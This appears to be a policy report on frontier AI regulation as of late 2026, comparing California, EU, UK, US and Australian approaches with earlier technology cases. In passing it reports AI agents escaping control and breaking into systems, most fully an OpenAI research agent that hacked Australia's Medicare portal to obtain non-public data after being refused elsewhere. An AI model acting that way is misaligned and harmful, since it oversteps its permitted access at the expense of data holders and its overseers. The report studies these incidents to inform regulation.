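These cases give some support to Dickinson's argument that general law can deal with new technologies, but they also show that it tends to take effect late. California counties and cities sued lead paint makers under nuisance law in 2000 and settled for $305m in 2019. A judge may take less time to rule on OpenAI, but developers release several generations of models in even a year.

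### What outsiders can see of compliance

It is hard to tell how well developers are complying. Those covered by SB 53 report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps the reports confidential. The office will publish anonymised totals from 2027, so nobody outside government can count the reports during the law's first year.

The disclosures so far suggest that voluntary reporting leaves a lot out. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. A month later, Bonta's complaint alleged that OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times. The two counts may use different definitions, but the larger one became public only because an official with legal powers had investigated.

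Reports to other governments were no better. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) says that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and that the government did not hear about it until September. In Europe, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a corporate blog post. By then, the duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it.

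Safety frameworks are easier to track because they are public. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 came into force, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. SB 53 did nothing to prevent this, since a developer can comply by publishing a weaker framework and explaining why. The timing doesn't show that the law caused the change.

Compliance with simple disclosure duties is better documented. Another California law, AB 2013, has required developers since January 2026 to publish summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted theirs, while xAI has sued to block the law.

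### Does any law require enough safety?

A company can publish a framework, follow it exactly and still build something dangerous if the framework requires too little. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, says "no law on the books and no proposal on offer" requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately.

This is a fair description of California's law and New York's. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* separates checking whether a developer follows its framework from checking whether the framework is good enough. An official enforcing SB 53 can do only the first. If a developer's framework promised one day of testing before release, and the developer tested for one day, the official would have no grounds to object to the framework. Illinois's outside evaluators may produce better evidence about a model, but evidence of a danger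 does not itself oblige the developer to reduce it to a set level.

The claim is too strong if it includes the EU. Article 55 obliges developers to mitigate systemic risks and to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". A developer that studied a serious risk carefully but did almost nothing about it would not meet the duty to mitigate, whatever its paperwork. The Commission can evaluate the model and, if it has a serious and substantiated concern, tell the developer to do more.

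But the EU requires adequate mitigation without saying how much is enough. Under the code, each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and two companies could set very different ones. The AI Office can object, but until it does so in a real case, or a court rules on one, developers will have to guess the minimum.

The second half of ARI's claim also leaves out some history. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from using models that pose what a California State Assembly analysis called "an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harms". That is a standard of adequacy, although a vague one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53, which replaced it a year later, has no such standard. The British committee's proposed duty to prevent harm would also require more than publishing a plan.

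### Slow laws, old thresholds and small agencies

Critics of statute complain first about delay, and the AI laws passed so far have been slow to take effect. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its duties on general-purpose models until August 2026. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack 12 days before those enforcement powers began. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and developers have until January 2027 to prepare for it. The American government, by contrast, took Anthropic's models offline within about a day of hearing about a flaw. However, the delay comes mostly from passing the first law. The Commission sent formal questions within about three weeks of gaining its powers.

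Thresholds based on computing power are a more lasting problem. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The law he signed a year later kept the 10²⁶ threshold and applied its full duties only to developers above a minimum revenue.

CSIS cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, which in May 2026 counted only three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. None of them was among the most capable models by then. Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Much of SB 53 applies to a company once it has trained any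 model above that threshold, but the duty to publish a report on a new model applies only if that model is itself above the threshold. Some of the most capable models may therefore fall outside that duty.

The EU is better placed to keep up with the technology, because its threshold is ten times lower than SB 53's and the Commission can designate models that fall below it. SB 53's drafters considered letting the attorney general propose extending the law to less well-resourced developers, subject to the legislature's approval, but dropped the idea. An official who can extend a law in weeks will keep up better than a legislature, but with less democratic control.

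Laws also need people to enforce them. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is little more than one for each company that received a request in August. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Hirst and Hossain) reports that California's attorney general announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". A team the size of the EU's can investigate one serious incident properly, but it can't check every claim in every framework. Legislators who copy these laws without funding enforcement will mostly get company documents that regulators lack the staff to check.

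The cost to developers is probably the weakest objection to the laws now in force. The full duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, including the safety framework, apply only to companies with revenue above $500m a year, and most of those already write frameworks and test their models. Under SB 53, smaller developers of models above the computing threshold still have to publish reports on new models and report serious incidents, but they don't need a framework. Overlap is a more reasonable complaint, because one incident could require separate reports to Brussels, Sacramento, Albany and Springfield, with different deadlines and definitions. CSIS suggests a federal law modelled on the states' could reduce this burden.

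xAI argues in its lawsuit that AB 2013's disclosure requirements take its trade secrets without compensation, in breach of the Fifth Amendment, and force it to speak, in breach of the First. Sokhansanj points out that companies could use the same arguments against other transparency laws. If xAI wins, laws that require developers to publish their safety frameworks could also be vulnerable, while a duty to report confidentially to a regulator would be easier to defend.

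## What would a general duty to prevent harm add?

California's SB 53 mostly lets officials check whether a developer kept its own promises. A general duty would also let them judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a general duty on AI developers to prevent harm in November 2026, as one of five approaches that it thinks may have to work together. If a criminal used an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, a law against misusing models would help prosecutors pursue the criminal, and a digital rights law might give the patients a remedy. A targeted rule could make the developer report the incident, and an international convention could help if the developer were abroad. Of the five, only the general duty would require the developer to make its model harder to misuse if no one had already written a rule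 about that particular danger.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar view two months earlier. It wants those best able to prevent harm to be responsible for preventing it. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, the committee's recommendations would place due diligence duties on developers and on the organisations that use their systems. Due diligence usually means looking for risks properly, while a duty to prevent harm also requires a company to do enough about the risks it finds.

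To make the duty law, Parliament would have to decide whom it protects, how much it requires and who enforces it. Carnegie UK (2024), a charitable foundation, suggests modelling it on workplace safety law. It argues that when a company's decisions harm workers, customers or strangers, the law should make the company take that harm into account, whether or not the decisions involve AI.

### The workplace model

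British workplace safety law used to consist mainly of detailed rules. In 1972 a government inquiry led by Lord Robens counted nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations under them, and concluded that there was too much law. Parliament responded with the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which put a few broad duties above the detailed rules.

Section 2 of the Act requires employers to ensure the health, safety and welfare of their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 extends a similar duty to other people the business may put at risk. An AI law could copy this wording to protect people who have never used a developer's products, such as the patients in the hospital.

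Employers with five or more employees must also write a safety policy and show it to their staff. The policy resembles the safety frameworks that AI developers publish, but an employer that follows its policy exactly can still break the law if the policy is too weak.

An employer can breach these duties before anyone gets hurt. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum in London for exposing the public to a risk of legionella bacteria from its cooling towers, although prosecutors had not shown that anyone had inhaled them. Under an AI law that took the same approach, officials could act against a developer that tested a dangerous AI agent carelessly, even if the agent never escaped.

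The 1974 Act already covers some uses of AI. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces it, expects employers to assess the risks when AI affects safety at work, and to control them as far as is reasonably practicable, including risks from cyber attacks. The AI developer's duties are less clear. Section 6 puts duties on those who design or supply articles for use at work, and a member of the House of Lords asked ministers how far this applied to AI software, in a question reproduced by Parallel Parliament. Google DeepMind, as an employer based in London, also owes the section 3 duty to people it does not employ. Prosecutors could argue that an experiment that endangered hospital patients breached this duty, but section 3 covers only health and safety, so stealing a company's data would not breach it.

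HSE inspectors can order a business to fix a problem, or to stop an activity that risks serious injury. Breaking the general duties is a crime that courts can punish with unlimited fines. AISI has no comparable powers, so Parliament would have to give them to AISI or another body. Giving them to AISI might make developers less willing to show it their unreleased models.

### What counts as "reasonably practicable"?

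The usual test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The law required the Board to make the road secure unless doing so was not reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal said that an employer should weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble were in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The miner's widow won because the Board had not shown such a disproportion.

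The test may therefore require an employer to take a precaution that would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, such as one that costs £2m and prevents an expected £1m of harm. The courts have never fixed a ratio of costs to benefits. In evidence to the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, HSE suggested that costs could reach about three times the benefits for risks to workers, and up to ten times for high risks to the public.

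In a criminal case, prosecutors first have to prove that the employer exposed people to a risk. Section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 then makes the accused prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. When an MP asked for this burden to move to the prosecution, the minister Harold Walker refused, saying that defendants should already have considered what precautions were practicable as part of their duty (Hansard, 1975). The Court of Appeal accepted in 2002 that section 40 was compatible with the presumption of innocence.

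The burden of proof would matter even more for AI, because the company that built a model holds most of the evidence about it. Prosecutors could struggle to show that a ninth safety test was affordable and would have worked, but the developer would know what the test cost and why it decided against it. A careful developer would then have a good reason to keep records. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, argues that comprehensive documentation reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers.

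Approved codes of practice make the duty more specific. Breaking a code made under the 1974 Act is not in itself an offence, but if prosecutors show that an employer did not follow a relevant part, the court will treat the duty as breached unless the employer proves that it complied in some other way. Employers can therefore use a better method if they have one, and HSE can revise a code with a minister's consent rather than a new Act.

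A code of this kind could start from AISI's October 2026 list of best practice for developers. The list's advice on containing agents during tests would then carry legal weight, although developers could still use other methods. AISI thinks AI progress has already outpaced several current practices, so the code would need revising often.

### Did the 1974 Act save lives?

Elliott and Appleby report in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* that deaths at work in Britain have fallen from more than 650 a year when the Act became law to below 200. They call the Act's impact "startling", but accept that other social and economic trends may have contributed.

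One of those trends was the decline of dangerous industries. Britain's last deep coal mine closed in 2015. Such a decline can reduce deaths even if no workplace becomes safer. Suppose a country has one million people working in heavy industry, with 20 deaths a year per 100,000 workers, and nine million working in offices, with one death per 100,000. It has 290 deaths a year. If half the industrial workers move to office jobs, deaths fall by a third, to 195. Researchers can remove this effect by comparing death rates within each industry, but better machinery and medical care would still explain part of any remaining improvement.

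It is also hard to credit the British Act's broad wording for making work safer, because deaths at work also fell in the United States, which relied more heavily on detailed standards under its 1970 workplace safety law. The US government estimates that these deaths fell from about 38 a day in 1970 to 15 a day in 2023, even though the workforce grew much larger.

There is better evidence for inspections. In a 2012 study, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 California workplaces that officials had picked at random for a safety inspection with 409 similar workplaces that officials could have picked but didn't. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. Because the selection was random, the decline of dangerous industries can't explain the difference. The study shows that enforcing safety law can reduce injuries, but not whether a general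 duty works better than detailed rules.

Carnegie UK says the 1974 approach has "proven effective and futureproofed". "Futureproofed" is easier to defend, since the same general duties have applied to industries that barely existed when Parliament passed the Act. It is much less certain how many of the lives saved were due to the Act.

### An eight-week delay

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is good at hacking. Its safety team wants eight more weeks of testing, which would cost £40m in lost sales. The team fears a serious cyber incident that would do £5bn of damage to other people, and thinks the tests would reduce the chance of one by half a percentage point. (All the figures are invented.)

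The tests would then prevent an expected £25m of harm (0.5% of £5bn). An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour releasing the model now, but under the *Edwards* test the developer should probably wait, because the £40m cost is only 1.6 times the benefit, which is hard to call grossly disproportionate.

The developer can also work out how effective the tests would need to be. If C is the cost of the delay, H the harm from an incident, r the reduction in its probability and D the highest acceptable ratio of cost to benefit, the developer must wait if

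C ≤ D × r × H

The developer must wait if the tests would reduce the risk by at least 0.27 percentage points with a ratio of three, or 0.08 points with a ratio of ten. It therefore doesn't need an exact estimate if every plausible estimate is on the same side of the threshold.

This makes the test fairly easy to apply to cheap precautions. Suppose the developer could cut off its test agents' unnecessary internet access for £200,000. At a ratio of three, it would have to do so if this reduced the probability of the £5bn incident by at least one in 75,000. A company would find it very hard to defend skipping this precaution, even though nobody knows the exact risk.

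### When nobody can estimate the risk

The eight-week delay is harder to judge if experts disagree about how much the tests would reduce the risk. If one expert expects a reduction of 0.05 percentage points and another expects two points, the expected benefit is £2.5m on the first estimate and £100m on the second. The delay costs 16 times as much as the lower figure but less than half the higher one, so the developer could justify delaying or not delaying by choosing which expert to rely on.

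Mine owners had long experience of rock falls, so they could at least say which underground roads were dangerous. A new AI model has no such record, and earlier models may be a poor guide if the new one can do things they couldn't. Delaying a release doesn't always provide the missing evidence. The British Safety Council's *AI in the workplace health and safety friend or foe* cites the British government's decision to pause new motorways without a hard shoulder until it had five years of safety data. Officials could collect that data because similar motorways were already open, but an unreleased model produces little information about how people will use it.

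Catastrophic risks make the problem worse. If the possible damage were £1tn, a ratio of three would require the £40m delay even if the delay reduced the probability of that damage by only one in 75,000. No test of an AI model can measure a change that small. The formula can therefore justify almost any delay or none, depending on whether the person using it takes the danger seriously or thinks it is practically zero.

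The burden of proof favours caution in some of these cases. If prosecutors have shown that a real risk existed and nobody knows how far the tests would have reduced it, the developer can't prove that waiting was grossly disproportionate. But the same would be true of a ninth or tenth week of testing. Without an agreed point at which a developer has done enough, a developer could be punished under the duty for any release that later went wrong.

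Employers rarely face this difficulty, because HSE generally starts from established good practice and most employers never need a formula. A frontier AI regulator would have to supply more of the answer itself, for example in a code stating how many weeks of testing are normally enough for a model with a given level of hacking ability. The number would be partly arbitrary, but developers would know it in advance. The Commons committee says decisions about acceptable risk must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament, and a code could put those decisions into practice.

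Britain also adds stronger controls where an accident could be catastrophic. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, although the 1974 Act's general duties already applied offshore. Regulations made in 1992 required the operator of each offshore installation to submit a safety case and get HSE to accept it. An AI law could similarly apply the general duty to all frontier developers and require official acceptance of a safety case only for the most dangerous models.

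### A narrower British bill

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with people from industry, universities and civil society, proposed a more limited law. The government was then drafting a bill that would reportedly have made companies' voluntary commitments binding and turned AISI into a separate public body. The paper supported binding duties to manage and report risks, but only for well-resourced developers of highly capable models. It recommended a bill based on principles that left technical details, such as thresholds and access to models, to officials and expert bodies.

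The paper proposes making AISI independent by law but not a regulator, because it could lose the industry's trust if it enforced rules. AISI would instead develop ways to test models and support outside assessors. As a warning, the paper cites the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier government body that was supposed to become independent but never did.

It is still unclear who would enforce the duties. The institute says a new regulator may eventually be necessary, and reports disagreement over whether to create one soon or give ministers interim powers. It also wants AISI to share relevant information with existing regulators, partly to help them hold developers to account. That would be useful, but it would weaken the separation that is meant to keep AISI trusted, because a developer penalised on AISI's evidence may not care which official imposed the penalty.

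The paper was also cautious because of when it was written. It argued that the systems of the time posed limited cyber and biological risks, so a restrictive approach was not yet justified. That argument is much weaker after the escapes and break-ins of 2026. The paper's advice on AISI remains more relevant and is compatible with a duty to prevent harm, since Parliament could have AISI test the models and another body enforce the law. The other body would need money. The institute noted that the government had given existing regulators £10m to build up their AI skills, compared with £400m for AISI until the end of the decade.

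### Three proposals in Congress

American legislators have proposed giving officials more power to stop a model. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws. None had become law by 4 December.

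| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | It sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

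In the eight-week case, the MONITOR Act would move the decision from the developer to an official. That would prevent the developer from choosing the most convenient expert, but the official would have no better data on the risk. The FRONTIER Act would also let the government intervene, but without a binding federal standard, the developer would know less in advance about how much testing was enough.

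The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a general duty, because it would make developers responsible for what their models do to outsiders. If an agent broke into another company's servers, the victim could seek compensation without having to identify a rule against that particular failure. But this liability requires a loss, whereas the 1974 Act covers risks that have not yet injured anyone. The draft would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

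All three proposals depend on officials being able to evaluate models quickly. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, identifies this problem in a plan OpenAI published in June. OpenAI proposed mandatory government testing before release, but the testers could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the testers missed a deadline. Khan concludes that the less capacity the testers have, the less the requirement binds developers. Anthropic proposed a stronger version the same month, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

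Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and a government team needs six weeks to test one. Two teams can test about 17 of the 20. Under OpenAI's plan, the other three could be released untested, while under a law that required approval, they would have to wait, and the companies would press officials to hurry. With a third team, the government could test all 20, if it could recruit people with the necessary skills.

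A general duty would also need capable officials, but it would still apply to the three models that nobody had time to test. Their developers would have to decide how much testing was reasonably practicable, knowing they might have to defend that decision in court.

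## What happened when other new technologies moved from expectations to duties?

Britain, the United States and Australia have all tried voluntary approaches to a new technology before turning to binding duties. The examples are connected devices, nanomaterials, automated vehicles and online platforms. Officials generally learned more once companies had to answer them, but it is harder to tell whether the duties made the products safer.

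### Connected devices in Britain

In 2018 many internet-connected products, such as baby monitors and smart doorbells, came with a default password that anyone could look up. Few of their makers gave outsiders a way to report a security flaw. The UK Government's *Secure by Design Report* proposed a voluntary code of practice with 13 guidelines, and the final version of the code followed that October. The government said it would prefer the market to solve the problem, but would consider making the guidelines compulsory if that didn't happen quickly.

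Professional Security reported that the computer maker HP and Centrica Hive, which sold smart heating controls, were the first companies to commit to the code. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2019) noted that the government was consulting on a law only seven months later. Many manufacturers need longer than that to redesign a product, so the voluntary code had hardly been tested. In 2020 a minister complained in a UK Government policy paper that change had "not been swift enough", but Parliament did not pass the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act until December 2022. Its security duties began in April 2024, five and a half years after the code.

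The duties cover three of the 13 guidelines. Makers of consumer devices may not use universal default passwords, must publish a contact for reporting flaws, and must say how long a product will get security updates. The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the law, using what the law firm Mishcon de Reya describes as a risk-based approach. The regulator can fine a company up to £10m or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

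Outsiders can easily check one of these duties. Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, give the share of popular manufacturers around the world with a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells security researchers how to report a flaw:

| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
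| 9.7% | 13.3% | 18.9% | 21.6% | 27.1% | 24.0% | 35.6% | 40.5% |

The largest rise, nearly 12 percentage points, came in 2024, the year the British duties took effect. But it started from a lower base, because the share had dipped in 2023, when the researchers greatly enlarged their sample. In their 2022 report, they had projected from the existing trend that the share would be just under 40% in 2025. It was 40.5%, so on this measure the result under the law was barely above the trend under the voluntary code.

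This probably understates the law's effect. The sample includes manufacturers that don't sell in Britain, and companies new to the sample are less likely to have a policy. Only 16 of the 68 companies added in 2025 had one. Some manufacturers also mention the British law in their new policies. And because the government had been talking about legislation since 2018, the earlier trend may partly reflect companies preparing for it.

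The figures from shops are better, though they have problems too. At the British retailers that Panesar and colleagues checked, the share of popular device makers with a policy rose from 73% in 2024 to 86% in 2025. At three American retailers it rose from 45% to 78%, although the United States had only a voluntary labelling scheme. A manufacturer that writes a policy for Britain can use it everywhere, so the British law may have helped American shoppers. But the researchers also began limiting the count to 15 manufacturers per retailer, which cut Walmart's list from 29 to 15. Some of the American improvement may come from leaving out less popular brands.

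Australia also published similar rules in 2025, and manufacturers were preparing for the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act. A company that wrote its first policy that year may have been responding to any of these laws.

A policy also does little good if nobody maintains it. Tefal, the kitchen appliance brand, printed the address of its policy in product manuals, but by 2025 the page no longer loaded. The British law also requires manufacturers to tell researchers when to expect a response, but only 27.7% both had a policy and did this.

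### Nanomaterials in Britain, the United States and France

Nanomaterials contain particles roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, and can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. In the mid-2000s governments knew little about which companies were making nanomaterials or how dangerous the materials were. Defra, Britain's environment department, planned a voluntary reporting scheme to gather the evidence it needed to decide on "appropriate controls". It consulted more than 120 organisations and got 37 replies in 12 weeks.

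The scheme itself, which ran from September 2006 to September 2008, received far fewer submissions. *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2007) reported six by April 2007, and Defra believed that more were on their way. *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2008) put the total at nine a year later. CSEP Library (2009), an American ethics library, put it at eleven by the seventh quarterly report, nine from industry and two from academics.

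Companies had little reason to take part in the scheme. Reporting took staff time and risked revealing commercial secrets. Firms often cooperate to make a law less likely, but here the data they reported could help the government decide to regulate them. Companies with worrying test results had the most to lose. Defra made no firm threat to compel the companies that stayed away.

The US Environmental Protection Agency did somewhat better with its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, launched in January 2008. In its interim report, the EPA counted 16 companies and trade associations that had sent information on 91 materials by the July deadline. By December, 29 had taken part. But the agency had identified more than 1,000 nanomaterials probably in commercial production, and the submissions covered less than a tenth of them, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary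 Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009). The fund campaigns for stronger environmental rules, but the figures come from the agency.

The agency called the programme a success but acknowledged that it had left gaps in the safety data. It was considering using its existing powers under the Toxic Substances Control Act to fill them. A compulsory reporting rule took effect only in August 2017, nine years after the first voluntary deadline. An agency may therefore leave a weak voluntary programme in place for years even when it already has the power to impose a duty.

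Since 2013, France has required any company that produces, imports or distributes at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial in a year to declare it. The government received 3,409 declarations in the first year and 10,417 in the second. The penalty for failing to declare is only €3,000, plus €300 for each day of delay, so fear of a large fine can't explain the response.

These totals exaggerate the difference. Each French declaration covers one substance at one company, and distributors must declare as well as producers, so a single material can be counted many times as it moves down the supply chain. The French register also opened more than six years after the British scheme, when companies were using more nanomaterials and knew more about them. But even if only one in 100 of the first year's French declarations was comparable to a British submission, France would have had about three times Britain's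 total.

Getting companies to file a declaration was easier than getting good data. ANSES, the French agency that manages the register, reported in 2020 that much of the information describing the materials was missing or unusable. Because of the duty, the government knew which companies to ask, but officials still had to check the answers.

### Automated vehicles in the United States

In September 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, invited companies developing automated driving systems to publish safety self-assessments. It suggested 12 topics, including how a vehicle detects objects and what it does when something fails. The agency set no deadline, did not threaten companies that didn't publish, and did not approve or reject the assessments.

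In March 2018 an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber did not publish a voluntary safety assessment until that November. When federal crash investigators reported on the case a year later, 16 developers had published assessments, while more than 60 companies had permits to test automated vehicles in California alone. The investigators recommended making the assessments compulsory and having NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, evaluate them.

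In June 2021, NHTSA ordered more than 100 named companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot. They had to report the most serious crashes within a day of learning about them. NHTSA did not need a new law because it already had the power to demand information about possible safety defects. It could fine a company more than $20,000 a day for failing to report.

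In roughly the first ten months, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving automated driving systems. Tesla accounted for 273 of the driver assistance crashes. This doesn't prove its cars were more dangerous, since Tesla had many such cars on the road and could detect crashes remotely, while some rivals learned of a crash only if a customer complained. Without the number of miles driven, no one can tell from the reports which system is safest. But the reports gave investigators hundreds of specific crashes to examine, which they couldn't have gotten from companies' descriptions of their own safety practices.

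The self-assessments and the crash reports also covered different information, so this case doesn't show what would have happened if NHTSA had made the assessments compulsory. A company could meet a duty to publish an assessment with a promotional brochure, whereas a crash report has to give details that police records or video may contradict.

In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, left out the dragging. The company agreed in 2024 to pay the agency $1.5m, and later admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla for reporting some crashes months late. The duty to report crashes did not stop companies from reporting late or leaving things out, but officials could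 investigate when they did.

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The 2025 amendment gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes and exempted some driver assistance crashes in which the only damage was to a vehicle that needed towing. This spared companies some paperwork on minor crashes, but a fall in reports after June 2025 may not mean fewer crashes.

### Online safety in Australia

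Australia combined expectations with a duty to report on them. In January 2022 the government issued its Basic Online Safety Expectations, under which platforms should, for example, take reasonable steps to keep their users safe. A platform doesn't break the law by ignoring the expectations, but the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, can order it to report on how it is meeting them and can seek a penalty if it doesn't respond.

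The answers included facts the platforms had not volunteered. In the first set, published in December 2022, the messaging company Snap said it typically took four minutes to respond to a user's report of child sexual exploitation, while Microsoft said it took two days. Twitter, later renamed X, disclosed that the share of child sexual exploitation material in public posts that it detected itself fell from 90% to 75% in the three months after Elon Musk bought the company.

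Even a binding duty can be slow to work when the fine is small and the company is determined to resist. X left some of the commissioner's questions blank and gave incomplete answers to others. In October 2023 the commissioner fined it A$610,500. X refused to pay and went to court. It argued that it did not have to answer because the regulator had sent the questions to Twitter, a company that no longer existed after a merger. The Federal Court rejected this argument in October 2024, and X lost an appeal in 2025, more than two years after the commissioner had asked the questions.

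The larger weakness was that the commissioner could not use the expectations to order a company to improve, even if it admitted, for example, that it took days to deal with reports of child abuse. The commissioner could publish that fact. Separate industry codes and standards were enforceable, but they covered only particular kinds of harmful content.

An independent review in 2024 recommended a duty of care, which would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026) summarises the review's conclusion that the existing framework had not kept pace with change online. According to the law firm Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026), the government published a draft law in September 2026 that would replace both the expectations and the industry codes, and gave the public two weeks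 to comment.

Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November. The government agreed to raise the maximum penalty from A$109m to 5% of a company's global revenue to get the Act through the Senate (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*, 2026). Users can also sue platforms (Stan, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*, 2026). The Act covers AI chatbots, games and apps.

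Opponents think the duty is too vague. The US ambassador warned that "vaguely defined 'harms'", backed by such large penalties, would push platforms to censor lawful speech. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election. A platform that can't tell what a regulator will consider harmful does have a reason to delete too much, and larger penalties strengthen that reason.

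It is too early to know whether platforms will become safer. The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) would start the duty 12 months after the bill became law. If the final Act kept that timetable, the first evidence will come in 2028 at the earliest, perhaps around the time voters decide whether to keep the law.

### The Medicare breach

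Australia had also taken a mostly voluntary approach to AI. It published a voluntary safety standard in 2024, and in December 2025 the government put aside plans for mandatory safeguards and chose to rely mainly on existing laws. The government changed its approach after an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out an unusually detailed timeline from documents released in parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, it hacked into Medicare's statistics service and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

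OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company told the government on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the security flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and the officials in charge of national cyber security nine days after the email.

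A duty to report would have shortened only part of this delay. OpenAI told the government 83 days after the breach. If the law had required a report within 72 hours of discovery, the government would have heard by 15 August, about 26 days sooner. But the duty wouldn't have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. To shorten those, a law would also have to require developers to monitor their agents. The government could have avoided most of its own nine-day delay by giving companies an emergency contact.

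On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "completely unacceptable", although its direct effects were minor. He announced an AI regulator and legislation covering all frontier developers operating in Australia. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) says that developers would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls in place throughout development and use, and quickly notify the government of incidents. These requirements would cover even internal agents like the one that broke into Medicare.

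The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned after the breach, including one to consider new criminal offences. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a possible "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model did something harmful that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. This resembles the general duty discussed in the previous section, except that prosecutors could act only after the harm had occurred.

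The Australian government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people capable of testing the models. Like Britain, Australia relies on American companies for the most advanced AI. Jonathan Reynolds has argued that Britain could lose access to that AI if it passes a law of its own. His argument will look much weaker if Australia passes its law and the companies stay, and stronger if they withdraw their newest models.

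### The successes that need no law

These cases make voluntary approaches look worse than they are, because governments tend to legislate where expectations have failed. Suppose officials make voluntary requests in 100 industries, 60 cooperate, and the government passes laws for 30 of the other 40. Anyone who studied only those 30 laws would find that the voluntary stage had failed every time, although it had worked in most industries. The cases therefore can't show how often expectations fail. They are better evidence of what a duty adds once an expectation has failed, although laws often pass when public concern is high and companies may be improving anyway.

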